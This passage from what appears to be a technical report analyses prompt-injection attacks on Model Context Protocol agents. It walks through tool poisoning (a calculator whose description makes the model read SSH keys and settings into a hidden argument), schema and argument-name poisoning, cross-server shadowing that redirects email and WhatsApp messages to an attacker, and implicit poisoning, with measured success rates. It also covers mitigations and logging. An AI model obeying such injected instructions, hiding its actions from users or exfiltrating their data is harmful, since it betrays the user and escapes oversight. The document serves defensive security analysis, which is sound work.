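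The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap, updated on November 16, sets the next release for March 30, 2027, and doesn't list trust or sensitivity labels among its priorities. Its "primitive annotations" item covers different labels, which mark the intended audience and priority of a piece of content. Few developers use them, and the maintainers may drop them. Work outside the priorities can still be accepted, but it waits longer and must meet a higher standard. Because both proposals were opened before the new release cycle, they also need a working group or the core maintainers to sponsor them before their next formal review.

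WebMCP, a separate design for tools in web browsers, already has a related label. *WebMCPAnnotation interface*, a page in the documentation for the browser-control library Puppeteer, includes an `untrustedContent` hint for tools whose output may contain text from users or other third parties. Like the labels for suspicious content in Morrow's list, this hint is a warning, so a host risks little by acting on it. Such labels would help most with an honest server that fetches other people's text, as in the calendar attack, and much less with a malicious server, whose author could leave them out.

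### Why using a tool involves unverified text

Better labels would still leave the host with a definition from someone else. The reason can be put as a short argument:

1. The model needs a tool's description to use the tool.
2. The server's author writes the description.
3. The host cannot verify the description from its text alone.
4. So a host that lets the model use the tool accepts some unverified text.

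The first premise is roughly right. In an example from Hasan (2026), a user asks for Apple's third-quarter income in 2025, and the model calls `get_financial_statement` with the arguments `AAPL` and `quarterly_income_statement`. The model might have learned Apple's stock symbol in training, but without the tool's definition it would have to guess the exact name of the statement type. MCP's advice to server authors relies on this dependence. If a shopping basket expires after 24 hours, the author should state that in the description of the tool that creates it, "so the model can see it" when deciding whether to create one.

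A simple tool might need no description, as in code mode. For example, a model could probably guess what `get_weather` does with a location. But the server's author also writes the tool's name, so the model still needs some of the author's text about the tool, though not always a full paragraph. Tool search only changes when the model reads that text.

The second premise describes the usual practice in MCP, but a host's developer could write their own descriptions of the tools, as developers routinely did with function calling in 2023. Replacing all of a server's text would remove any instructions a malicious author had hidden there. It would also be a lot of work for a host with hundreds of tools, and someone would have to repeat it whenever a tool changed. Unless the developer could examine or test the server's code, the new descriptions would still depend on the author's account of what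 each tool does.

The third premise holds because it includes the words "from its text alone". Reading a description can reveal a problem. If a weather tool's description mentions the user's email, a reviewer has reason to be suspicious without seeing any code. But reading cannot confirm that "returns the temperature and sky conditions in one city" is a complete description, because the same words would fit a tool that also stores the location.

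A reviewer deciding whether to trust a local server may be able to read its source code, or run it in a sandbox and watch its network traffic. A remote server's code stays on the operator's machines, and the server could behave well during a test but differently afterwards.

The conclusion therefore applies to servers written by outsiders, and most strongly to remote ones. A company that wrote the server itself can check the description against its own code. A host can also accept a description while limiting what the model can do in response to it. The Model Context Protocol maintainers advise client developers to use untrusted annotations mainly to improve the interface, and to base safety guarantees on deterministic controls, which are fixed software rules that don't depend on the model's judgment. The same approach makes sense for descriptions. In a host with only a weather tool and no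 private data, a false description may lead to a wrong forecast, but if the host can also read and send the user's email, the model could do far more harm by acting on the same description.

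## Instructions hidden in tool definitions

A wrong description may be an honest mistake or a deliberate attempt to steer the model. **Tool poisoning** is a form of prompt injection in which someone writes text into a field of a tool definition that the model reads, to make it do something the user and the host's developer would not want. The tool's code can be harmless, because the attack works through the model's reading of the text.

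The term comes from *MCP Security Notification*, published on April 1, 2025 by Invariant Labs, which makes security software for AI agents. The notification defines the attack more narrowly, as malicious instructions in a tool's description that the model can see but users can't. That definition fits the case the company tested, but the same instructions can work from other fields, and they reach the model whether or not the host shows them to the user.

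### The calculator demonstration

Invariant Labs ran its experiment in Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent that can open files and run commands. The researchers connected Cursor to their own server, which offered a calculator for adding two numbers. The attack went like this:

1. The tool definition listed three arguments: two whole numbers and a piece of text called `sidenote`.
2. The description began with an accurate line about adding two numbers. Below it was a block, marked as important, with instructions to open the file where Cursor keeps its MCP settings and copy the contents into `sidenote`. The model was to do the same with the user's private SSH key, a file that lets its holder log in to other computers as the user. According to the block, the tool would not work otherwise. Further instructions were to talk the user through the mathematics of addition and not to mention the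 files.
3. The user asked for a simple sum.
4. The model opened the files through Cursor and wrote a request containing the two numbers and the files' contents.
5. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call. The dialog showed a short summary with the tool's name, and even its expanded view left out the key.
6. The user confirmed, and Cursor sent everything to the server.

The settings file is valuable because it often contains credentials for other servers. Luca Beurer-Kellner (2025), one of the two researchers, wrote on his own site that Cursor showed the user that the tool existed but did not show its description. The model's output described the extra argument as "adding context for personalization".

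In the published code, the calculator adds the two numbers and ignores `sidenote`, so a programmer who reviewed only the function's logic would find nothing wrong. A real attacker would need just one more line to save the data passed in `sidenote`.

This result is less impressive than it seems because the server in the experiment was local. A local server usually has the same file access as the user who runs it, so a malicious one could read the SSH key without the model's help. The attack is more useful when the server is remote or sandboxed, because the host can then read user files that the server can't. It is also useful to an attacker who expects someone to check the server's code.

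Invariant Labs named Anthropic, OpenAI and Zapier as susceptible too, and wrote that the attack would work in any client that doesn't properly validate or display descriptions. But its published experiments used only Cursor. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 test of almost the same calculator on seven hosts, which it calls clients. The test used a dummy secret file instead of the SSH key.

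| Host | Model | Result | Visibility of arguments to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Partial |
| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok Code Fast 1 | Safe | High |
| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Partial |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Partial | Partial |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Partial | Partial |
| Langflow | Claude Opus 4 | Partial | Low |
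| Cursor | Several, on the default setting | Unsafe | Low |

Cursor still sent both files without a warning seven months after Invariant Labs published the attack. In the three safe hosts, the model refused to read the files, and Cline also warned the user about possible data theft. The "partial" category is loose and covers hosts that ran the tool with some restrictions on file access or on what the user could see.

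Huang and colleagues argue that the choice of host matters more than the choice of model. Claude Code did worse than Claude Desktop with the same model, which supports their argument. Cursor provides weaker evidence because it used a different selection of models, so its failure could be due to the host, the models or both. The models also date from 2025, and the test gives one verdict per host rather than a success rate.

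### Why each step works

The attack depends on the model receiving the full tool description, as it normally does in tool use. In Embrace The Red's *MCP*, a security researcher confirmed this for Claude Desktop by getting it to print the part of its system prompt that lists the tools. The printed text included the descriptions and parameter names from the server.

An instruction to read a file first also resembles the guidance in legitimate tool descriptions, such as a note that the model must look up a customer number before calling a billing tool. To reject the malicious instruction, the model has to recognize that adding numbers doesn't require an SSH key.

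Users are less likely to notice the attack because the host doesn't show them everything. Cursor hid both the tool description, which contained the instructions, and the full arguments, which would have revealed their effect. Huang and colleagues found that Claude Desktop and Cline did display every argument in their approval dialogs, but users had to scroll sideways to see long values in full. Someone who approves calls out of habit could easily miss a password at the far end of a line.

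The `sidenote` argument gives the attacker a way to get stolen data off the user's computer. The model reads a file through the host, then sends the contents to the server in the tool call. The definition lists `sidenote` as ordinary text, so a private key passes the same format check as a harmless comment. The argument is also required, so the model must put something in it to make a valid call.

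If a host loads every tool definition at the start, the model receives any malicious text in them before the user types a question. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) introduced the term "line jumping" for this, because the text reaches the model before the checks that protect tool calls. In the company's tests, one tool's description changed the commands the model wrote for other tools, even if the model never called the first tool.

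In a more playful example from Embrace The Red, the researcher wrote a tool that returned a message of the day and added a line to its description. The line asked the model to tell a joke about hacked AI systems in a pirate's voice and not to call the tool afterwards. When the researcher requested the message of the day, Claude told the joke and did not call the tool, so an approval screen for tool calls would have had nothing to show the user.

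### Names and other fields in the schema

Invariant Labs put its instructions in the tool's description, but the model also reads other parts of the definition. Kosman (2025), in *Poison everywhere*, tested several of these parts for the security company CyberArk and called the wider attack full-schema poisoning. Kosman altered the Python MCP library so that a calculator server would return instructions in different parts of its input schema, and connected the server to Cursor.

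| Location of the instruction | Result | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| An argument's type | Failed | Cursor rejected the schema as invalid. |
| The list of required arguments | Partly worked | The model tried to follow the instruction, but Cursor rejected its call because of an unknown argument. |
| An extra, non-standard field | Worked | Cursor accepted the field and the model followed the instruction. |
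| An argument's name | Worked | The model inferred what to do from the name alone. |

Cursor's format checks stopped the type attack and interrupted the one that used the required list. Kosman points out that MCP doesn't require clients to check types this strictly, so others might let more through. The attack that used an extra field might work less well elsewhere, because a host or provider that rebuilds each definition from a fixed set of fields could drop an unfamiliar one before the model sees it.

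A malicious argument name is the hardest case for a reviewer because the definition need not contain a command. Kosman gave an argument a name that described its value as the contents of a private key file, and described the tool only as adding two numbers. The model still inferred that it should open the file to fill in the argument.

Pearcy (2025), of the security company HiddenLayer, had reported a similar effect two weeks earlier in *Exploiting MCP Tool Parameters*. Pearcy gave a calculator tool an extra argument named after the conversation history, and Claude Desktop, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, filled it with the conversation. Other argument names made the model reveal the system prompt, the list of tools from every connected server, and the inputs and results of earlier calls. All of this was already in the model's input, so it didn't have to open any files. Pearcy notes that responses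 varied between attempts and that finding names that worked took persistence.

Kosman lists default values among the fields the model reads, but none of the four tests put an instruction in one. A default can contain text, so it could plausibly carry an instruction wherever the host passes the whole schema to the model. Annotations are less suitable because a true-or-false label can't contain a sentence.

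Attacks can be less conspicuous than making the model open a key file. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed in *Subverting Tool Arguments* that a changed description can lead a model to choose a particular tool and give it an argument value picked by the attacker, even when the tool's schema and code stay the same.

These attacks also work outside MCP. McCauley, Kan and Bonner (2025) extended HiddenLayer's work to ordinary function calling and extracted system prompts and other sensitive information from models by OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Embrace The Red's researcher controlled a ChatGPT reply through the interface description of an action, the feature that replaced plugins. Willison argues that any model with tools is vulnerable if it might read untrusted text. MCP increases the exposure because it makes loading definitions written by strangers routine.

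### How tool poisoning differs from similar problems

Definitions of "tool poisoning" differ. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a classification of MCP attacks and defences, uses a definition close to Invariant Labs', covering malicious instructions in a tool's description or other metadata. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, also includes tool outputs in the test version of its MCP list. MITRE D3FEND's entry *AI Agent Tool Poisoning*, which comes from a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, also covers hidden program logic. That entry describes the corruption of benign tools already in use, so on a strict reading it would exclude the Invariant Labs calculator, which was malicious from the start. A report of "tool poisoning" could therefore refer to any of several attacks, and a defence that works against one may not work against another.

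**Injection in tool results.** In the calendar attack described earlier, the tool definitions were harmless, and the malicious text was in an event that the server fetched. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* puts such content in a separate category. A server can also write the malicious result itself. Kosman demonstrated a calculator with a clean definition that answered the first call with a false error message requesting the user's private key. The model read the key and tried again, and the calculator then returned the correct sum. Kosman calls this advanced tool poisoning, but the instruction is in the result, so inspecting the definition would not reveal it. The model also sees the malicious text only after calling the tool.

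**Malicious code with an accurate description.** Suppose an email tool is accurately described as sending a message, but its code also sends a secret copy to the server's author. The model has chosen the right tool and supplied the right arguments, so making it more resistant to prompt injection would not help. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Tool* uses "poisoned" for tools with either malicious code or prompt injections. Distinguishing the two is still useful when choosing a defence, although an attacker can combine them.

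A badly written tool description can cause harm even if its writer is honest. For example, an email tool's developer might write "always use this when the user mentions a message", intending to be helpful. The model could then send a message that the user only wanted to draft. The remedy is to correct the wording. OWASP's definition also requires an adversary, so it doesn't cover this case. But a reader may not be able to tell from the text whether the writer was careless or hostile, so a host may need to block the tool before anyone knows.

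### When a tool asks for more than it needs

The purpose of a tool's author is hardest to judge when the tool just asks for too much data. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for attacks on MCP agents, treats this as a separate attack called an out-of-scope parameter. Its example is a tool that asks for the name of the language model in use, which the tool doesn't need. *MCP-38* (2026), a list of 38 threats, also separates overly broad requests from instructions in the descriptions of a tool or its parameters.

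One weather tool might request a street address when a city would be enough. Another might request the whole conversation, supposedly to make the forecast more relevant. A third might request the contents of the user's password file, with a warning that the forecast will fail without them.

The password request is tool poisoning, since it serves no purpose in a forecast and relies on a false claim. The street address request probably isn't, because a precise location can improve a forecast, and an author who openly collects too much personal data may just have poor privacy habits. It would be poisoning if the author had added the field to collect addresses that users wouldn't knowingly give.

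The conversation request falls between them. Some developers might have a legitimate use for the context, but most of what people discuss with an assistant has nothing to do with the weather, and few users would expect a weather company to receive it. Without knowing the developer's purpose, a reviewer can only compare the data requested with the tool's stated job. By that test, Pearcy's calculator is clearly poisoned, because adding two numbers doesn't require the conversation history. Pearcy included the argument specifically to extract that history.

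A host can protect the user by refusing to send the conversation to a weather service, whether or not the tool's author meant harm.

A careful attacker can make the comparison much harder by choosing a plausible excuse. In a scenario from a June 30 warning by Microsoft (2026), a finance team's agent has access to approved supplier records, Outlook and an outside service that checks suppliers' bank details. The service's description changes to include hidden instructions to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices, summarize them and send the summary as an extra parameter, giving fraud detection as the reason.

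An analyst then asks a routine question about one supplier. The agent gathers the invoices, which the analyst has permission to see, and sends the summary to a service the company has approved. The service returns a believable answer and passes the summary to the attacker. Unlike the calculator's request for an SSH key, the request for invoices sounds relevant to the tool's job, since a real fraud check might well need some payment history.

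Microsoft presents this as an attack pattern and doesn't name an affected company. It says the pattern reflects techniques observed against a growing range of business agents in 2026, but its warning doesn't include a count of incidents.

Microsoft advises treating tool descriptions as system prompts and reviewing changes to them just as carefully. It also recommends checking for commands that don't belong in documentation, with its own detection product among other means. These checks could catch the block in the Invariant Labs calculator. They would be less reliable for the invoice request, because legitimate descriptions also contain commands, and a reviewer would need to know how the fraud check works to judge whether it needs thirty invoices.

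## How one server's text can affect another server's tools

In the calculator and invoice attacks, the stolen data went to the attacker's own tool. But a tool definition can also change how the model uses tools from other servers, in which case the attacker's tool may never run.

### What separate connections protect

The Model Context Protocol uses separate connections to implement its principle that servers should not "see into" one another. A weather server, for example, can't intercept a call to an email server or read the reply. The separation is weaker between two local servers, because both may be able to read the same files on the user's computer.

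The separation between servers ends in the model's input, which contains text from all of them. A weather server's developer can put a sentence about sending email in its tool description, and the model will read it along with the email tool's own description. MCP does not require a tool's description to discuss only that tool.

Under the principle, a server also should not be able to read the whole conversation, but the model can send the conversation to the server. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes a tool description that has no visible effect until the user types a common phrase such as "thank you". The model then forwards every message up to that point to the attacker.

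### Shadowing

**Shadowing** means using one server's text to change how the model uses another server's tool. Invariant Labs demonstrated it in the same April 2025 notification as the calculator attack. It connected Cursor to a legitimate server for sending email and a malicious one for adding numbers. The adding tool's description contained a false claim that all email had to go to a particular address for technical reasons. Cursor's agent didn't have to call the adding tool to be affected. It sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient.

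The malicious text can also arrive in a tool's result and stay in the model's input, where it affects later calls to other servers. Another variant in *MCP-38* adds an argument to a call to a legitimate tool, such as a blind-copy address on an email. The intended recipient still gets the email, so the user has less reason to suspect anything.

### The WhatsApp demonstration

Six days after the notification, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) applied shadowing to private messages. The honest server was whatsapp-mcp, which lets an agent read and send the user's WhatsApp messages. The malicious server offered a "fact of the day". The attack on Cursor went as follows:

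1. The user connected both servers. The malicious server initially gave its tool a harmless description, which the user approved.
2. The second time it started, the malicious server supplied a different description. This one contained instructions for using WhatsApp's `send_message` tool: send to the attacker's number, and include the chats that the model had already retrieved. It falsely presented the number as a relay that would pass the message on.
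3. The user asked the agent to send a WhatsApp message.
4. The model wrote a request to the honest server's `send_message` tool, with the attacker's number as the recipient and the chat data after the user's text.
5. Cursor asked the user to confirm. The dialog showed an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like a message saying only "Hi". The user would have had to scroll right to see the rest.
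6. The user confirmed, and whatsapp-mcp sent the data to the attacker through WhatsApp.

WhatsApp's encryption didn't help, because it protects a message on its way to the recipient, and the recipient was the attacker. Running the malicious server in a sandbox wouldn't have helped either, since its code did nothing harmful.

Invariant Labs says the attack can take the user's entire chat history, but only if that history is already in the model's input. The published attack copied the result of an earlier request to list chats, so what it can take depends on what that request returned. The demonstration shows that the attack can work but doesn't include a success rate.

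In a second experiment, the researchers removed the malicious server and put similar instructions in an ordinary WhatsApp message to the user. When the agent listed the user's chats, the model read the message and leaked the user's contacts. This attack was slightly harder to make work, and the researchers had to adapt the text to its surroundings. Invariant Labs suggests this may be because models are trained to give tool results less authority than tool descriptions. The experiment didn't test that explanation, but it would fit OpenAI's published rules, which give tool results no authority by default.

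### Poisoned tools that the model never calls

Researchers call an attack **implicit tool poisoning** when the model never calls the poisoned tool and a legitimate tool carries out the harmful action. Both shadowing attacks by Invariant Labs fit this description, but they only changed the arguments of a call the user wanted. Such an attack can also make the model call a different tool altogether.

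*MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. In its setup, a host connects to an honest server and to one that an attacker controls. The attacker can look up the honest server's tools but can't see the user's questions or the model's internals. In one example, the user asks to read a file, but the attacker's poisoned tool description leads the model to call the honest server's file-writing tool and alter an SSH key.

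The researchers used 548 cases from MCPTox, a set of tests based on 45 real servers. They compared its hand-written poisoned descriptions with automatically generated ones. An attack succeeded if the model called the legitimate tool the attacker chose. The table gives results for 10 of the 12 model settings, as percentages of valid responses.

| Model | Hand-written descriptions | Automated descriptions |
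|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 48.2 | 84.2 |
| o1-mini | 59.5 | 82.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.0 | 66.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.0 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-8b, reasoning on | 20.3 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-8b, reasoning off | 4.3 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3-32b, reasoning on | 45.1 | 69.9 |
| Qwen3-32b, reasoning off | 9.5 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3-235b, reasoning on | 32.5 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-235b, reasoning off | 8.0 | 16.5 |

The automated descriptions did better than the hand-written ones in all 12 settings, by more than ten percentage points in eight. The hand-written ones still succeeded about half the time or more on several models, so an attacker wouldn't necessarily need the automated method.

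Turning on reasoning, in which the model works through a problem before answering, made every Qwen3 model more vulnerable. Li and colleagues conclude that vulnerability tends to rise with capability. But the evidence on model size is mixed, because the largest Qwen3 model was less vulnerable than the middle-sized one whether reasoning was on or off.

A model can score low without ignoring the poisoned description. With reasoning off, the largest Qwen3 model called the poisoned tool in 53.7 percent of valid responses to the automated attack. The study counts these as failed attacks because the aim was to leave that tool unused, but a user would hardly consider them safe. The study also ran each setting only once, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

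### The confused deputy

Security researchers have long called this kind of problem the **confused deputy** problem. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone else induces to use that authority for their own ends. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler that had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. A customer could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer gave the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The write succeeded because the compiler had permission to write there and had no way to specify that it was acting for the customer.

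Hardy proposed replacing file names with capabilities. A capability is a reference that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. Customers would have had to supply a capability for the output file, and they couldn't have chosen the billing file because they had no capability for it.

In the WhatsApp attack, the deputy is the agent (the model plus the host that carries out its requests). The user had authorized the agent to send WhatsApp messages. The malicious server had no such authority, but its text determined where the message went. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) summarizes this type of attack as "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The honest server only carried out a valid request from an agent that had permission to make it.

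An AI agent is harder to protect than a compiler. One difference, which *Silent Egress* (2026) points out, is that an agent may know whom it works for and still be wrong about what that person wants. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) adds that instructions and data share one channel, which is the problem behind all prompt injection. It also notes that a model may respond differently to the same input, so passing a test doesn't guarantee that it will behave correctly next time.

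Capabilities would help only if they were narrow, such as one for messaging a single contact, which would have blocked messages to the attacker's number. A general capability to send WhatsApp messages would have allowed the attack.

Ordinary permission checks can fail for the same reason. Baig and colleagues tested tools that take an argument specifying which customer's records to read. The server checked that the caller had permission to read those records. In 41 trials, the model had a plausible pretext for requesting records outside its task. It requested them in 26, and the server returned them every time because the caller's login also covered those customers. The check worked as designed, but it covered only what the caller was allowed to read, which was more than the task required.

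The Model Context Protocol's *Security best practices* uses "confused deputy" for a different problem, which involves logins on servers that act as intermediaries for other services. An attacker exploits consent the user gave earlier to access the service without the user's approval. The guide requires these servers to obtain consent separately for each client, which wouldn't stop a misleading tool description. Its list of attacks doesn't include shadowing.

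### Why the logs may look normal

If the WhatsApp user later discovers the leak and checks the malicious server's log, they may find only a request for the server's list of tools, which every client sends. The log won't show a call to the fact tool because the model never made one. The attacker also controls that log and could alter it.

The honest server's log shows a valid call to `send_message` with the attacker's number, but not the text that led the model to use that number. In the earlier email attack, Invariant Labs found that the changed recipient was visible in Cursor's interaction log only in the arguments of the call. An investigator who checked only which tools had run would see nothing suspicious, because the email tool was trusted.

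The host is in the best position to link the two servers in an investigation because it had both the malicious description and the request that followed. The Model Context Protocol tools page recommends that clients log tool usage for audits, but the host would also need to keep the version of each tool definition that the model read. Even then, the log would show only that the description came before the call, and the investigator would have to infer the link from the description's contents.

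### Tools with the same name

Two servers can also interfere with each other when their tools have the same name. If both have a tool called `send_message`, a request that contains only that name doesn't identify the server. A host that indexes tools by name might let the second tool replace the first. The user's message would then go to the wrong server, which could read the text and recipient even if the tool's description contained no instructions.

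Duplicate tool names are common. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* examined 1,470 servers in 2025 and found 775 tools whose names collided. The most common name was `search`, which appeared on 32 servers, while nine had a `send_message` tool. These figures cover the whole sample, so a user who connects only a few servers may have no collisions. Most collisions are probably accidental, since `search` is an obvious name for a search tool.

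The Model Context Protocol suggests using prefixes to distinguish tools with the same name, but requires no particular solution. It advises against telling servers apart by the names they give themselves, which may not be unique, so the host should assign the prefix. Claude Code adds prefixes, while OpenAI's kit for building agents reports an error when it finds duplicates. The error prevents a duplicate name from sending a call to the wrong server, but a tool with a unique name can still have a poisoned description.

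With prefixes, the host might offer `whatsapp_send_message` and `facts_send_message`, and each call would go to the right server. This would not have stopped the WhatsApp attack, in which the call went to the right server but the attacker had changed the recipient and the content. Prefixes also give an attacker a more precise way to refer to the target tool. The malicious descriptions in both of Invariant Labs' shadowing attacks identified the legitimate tool with a prefix.

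Some companies use "shadowing" both for replacing another server's tool and for changing how the model uses it. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* describes tool shadowing as a malicious server overriding a trusted server's tools, which could mean either problem, but only replacement has a simple fix.

### Why the risk depends on the combination

Reviewing each server separately can miss the risk that one server's text will affect another server's tools. The Model Context Protocol maintainers describe risk as a property of the session rather than of any single server.

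An AI agent is vulnerable to data theft when it has the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that MCP makes this combination easy to create by accident, because the protocol encourages users to mix tools from different sources. Companies have usually fixed such problems in their own products by blocking the route the data took, but they can't do this for every set of tools a user might combine.

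A user might have two honest tools and good reason to trust both of their definitions. One tool searches a folder of notes that the user wrote, and the other opens web pages.

| Tools in the session | Private data | Untrusted content | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes search | Yes | No | No |
| Web page reader | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The page reader can send data out because it sends a page's address to the website when it opens the page, and that address can contain other text. A model with only this tool has no private notes to include in the address. The notes search can find private data but has no connection to the internet.

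Suppose a user connects one server that searches their notes and another that reads web pages, then asks the model to compare an article about travel insurance with their notes. The article contains a hidden instruction to look for a passport number and include it in the address of another page. If the model complies, it calls the notes search, then the page reader, and the passport number ends up in the website's records.

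Neither tool is faulty, and an honest author could label both read-only because neither changes anything. A host that skips confirmation for read-only tools would then run both without asking the user. The host could learn from the page reader's `openWorldHint` label that its results may contain untrusted content, but not that the session also includes private notes.

A malicious tool description could contain the same instruction as the web page. If the user also connected a stranger's weather server, the model might read the instruction in that server's tool description before opening any article. Each server from an unknown author therefore adds untrusted content to the session, even if its tool only reports the temperature. A host could limit this exposure by keeping servers with different levels of trust in separate sessions.

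A single server can also meet all three conditions. Willison cites a GitHub server that could read private code and public issues, which anyone can write. It could also create pull requests (proposed code changes) that an attacker might be able to read. The WhatsApp server similarly gives the model private chats, messages from other people and a way to reply, which is why Invariant Labs' second experiment worked without a malicious server.

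Willison's rule covers data theft but not other kinds of damage. In the file example from Li and colleagues, the model altered an SSH key. This required a tool for writing files but no access to private data and no way to send anything out, so blocking every outgoing message would not have protected the key.

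## Prompt templates and other text supplied by servers

A server can add text to the model's context without using a tool definition. It can offer prompt templates and resources, send general instructions about itself, ask the host's model to generate text, and ask the user questions. Researchers have tested these routes much less than tool definitions, although text from some of them ends up in the system prompt or in messages marked as the user's.

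### Selecting a prompt template

Under Model Context Protocol's *Prompts* (2026), the weather server's template for planning a week's outdoor work would reach the conversation like this:

1. The client sends a `prompts/list` request, and the server replies with a list of its templates.
2. The host displays them, typically as slash commands. The user types a slash, picks "Plan outdoor work" and enters "Paris" as the city.
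3. The client sends the template's name and the city to the server in a `prompts/get` request.
4. The server returns one or more finished messages, and the host adds them to the conversation.

The template's entry in the list could look like this:

```json
{
  "title": "Plan outdoor work",
  "name": "plan_outdoor_week",
  "description": "Fits outdoor jobs around the forecast",
  "arguments": [
    { "required": true, "name": "city" }
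  ]
}
```

After the user selects it, the main part of the server's reply could be:

```json
{
  "messages": [{
    "content": {
      "text": "Look up this week's forecast for Paris and suggest two dry mornings for outdoor work.",
      "type": "text"
    },
    "role": "user"
  }]
}
```

The list entry doesn't include the wording of the request. The host has to fetch the template to get the wording, and MCP doesn't require the host to show it to the user. The server can also return different wording each time the host fetches the template.

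Every message in the reply has the role "user" or "assistant". The message above has the user's role, so the model would normally read it as if the user had typed it. A message with the assistant's role would look like something the model had written earlier. Such a message might serve as a sample answer, but a malicious author could use it to make it seem that the model had already agreed to something. A template's messages can't have the system role, and the host still decides how to present them to the model.

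Step 3 sends the user's data to the server before the model reads anything. In the specification's example, a code review template takes the user's code as an argument. The server receives all the code and returns it inside a request for a review.

### Who chooses prompts, resources and tools

MCP is designed for users to choose prompt templates, applications to choose resources, and models to choose tools. The specification calls prompts "user-controlled", but explains that this means the user decides when to use a prompt, while the server defines its content.

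Model Context Protocol's *Resources* (2026) lets the host decide how resources are selected. The host can show the user a list or a search box, or include resources automatically, based on fixed rules or the model's selection. With automatic inclusion, the model may read a document that the user has never seen.

A server can influence this selection by giving each resource a priority from 0 to 1, where 1 means the resource is effectively required. A malicious server could give all its resources top priority, but this would have little effect on most hosts today because few developers use these labels. The page's security rules cover resource addresses, file paths and access permissions, but not instructions hidden in a resource's text.

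A prompt template can also contain a whole resource, so a user who chooses a template may add a document to the conversation that the application would not have selected.

### What the user's choice protects

A template's messages reach the model only if the user selects the template, whereas some hosts show the model all their tool definitions at the start. An attacker who relies on a template therefore has to persuade the user to pick it, for instance with an attractive title.

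The user's choice gives much less protection against the template's contents. Suppose the user selects "Plan outdoor work" and the server returns the request above with an extra instruction to recommend a particular umbrella shop. The user approved only the title, but the model would receive the instruction in a message with the user's role.

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the umbrella line would therefore have the user's authority, but the same line in a tool result would have no authority by default, even though the same server wrote both.

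A reasonable compromise would be to give a template the user's authority for the task its title and description disclosed, and to treat anything else in it as the server's text. Some authority makes sense because the user asked the host to send the template, and it is useless if the model won't follow it. But a user who saw only a title had no chance to object to the rest. Under this compromise, the model would follow the request for a plan and ignore the umbrella line.

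This rule would sometimes be hard to apply. A template for planning outdoor work might reasonably include an instruction to check the user's calendar, even if its title doesn't mention a calendar. The host can make such cases easier to judge by putting the template's text in the input box, where the user can read and edit it before sending. Sending the text is then stronger evidence that the user approved it, although many people won't read a long template closely.

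The specification requires implementations to validate prompt inputs and outputs carefully to prevent injection attacks, but it doesn't explain how. A format check would accept the umbrella line, because the line is ordinary text in a valid message.

### Tests of malicious prompt templates

We have very little evidence on how often malicious templates succeed. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026), the largest measurement of tool poisoning that year, did not test malicious templates because the frameworks it studied, code libraries for building agents, offered no way to use templates.

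Templates may be common despite that gap. A post on the MCP project's blog described prompts as frequently implemented and used (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Templates are meant for people choosing from a menu, so chat programs and code editors would be better places to test them than developer libraries.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When MCP Servers Attack*, did cover templates. They divided attacks by malicious servers into twelve categories, three of which concern templates:

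- **Metadata.** A name or description tempts the user to select the template, or its arguments request too much information.
- **Code.** The server runs malicious code when it handles the template, or manipulates the suggestions a user sees while filling in an argument.
- **Output.** The returned messages distort what the user wanted or overload the system.

The researchers built working examples for every category and tried them on several combinations of host and model. They found that an attack's success depended on the host's design, the model's safety training and the user's awareness. These tests are good evidence that a template can carry an attack, but demonstrations from 2025 are a poor basis for estimating how often today's models would follow a malicious template.

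### Server instructions

Until July 2026, a server sent its `instructions` to every client during the opening handshake. According to *Server Instructions in Practice*, a third-party guide on modelcontextprotocol.info, a server now sends this text only in reply to `server/discover`, so a client that skips this call never receives it.

Clients can also cache the reply for a period the server suggests. MCP has no notification for when the instructions change, so a host may keep using an old version after the author has corrected it.

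Large companies write these instructions expecting that some hosts will put them in the system prompt. When GitHub (2025) announced instructions for its own server, it wrote that the feature "acts like a system prompt". Microsoft (2025) uses the field in its Azure server to give models the company's preferred practices for cloud software. Some hosts may ignore the field, so a server's developer can't assume the model receives the instructions.

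The MCP project's blog post recommends using server instructions for information that doesn't fit in any single tool description, such as the order in which to call tools or a shared rate limit. It advises server authors to leave out marketing claims and anything unrelated to the server, such as a request to talk like a pirate. An attacker can ignore this advice, and a host that copies the instructions into the system prompt without review would pass such requests to the model.

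One of the post's examples of useful guidance shows why malicious instructions can be hard to filter. A database server supplies guidance that saving exported data requires another server's `write_file` tool. This guidance is benign, but like shadowing, it refers to another server's tools. A host that blocked every mention of other servers would block it too.

The post also reports a small test of whether instructions work. The test consisted of 40 code review sessions in the editor VS Code with GitHub's server, half of them with an instruction to follow a three-step procedure.

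| Model | Followed the procedure without the instruction | Followed it with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

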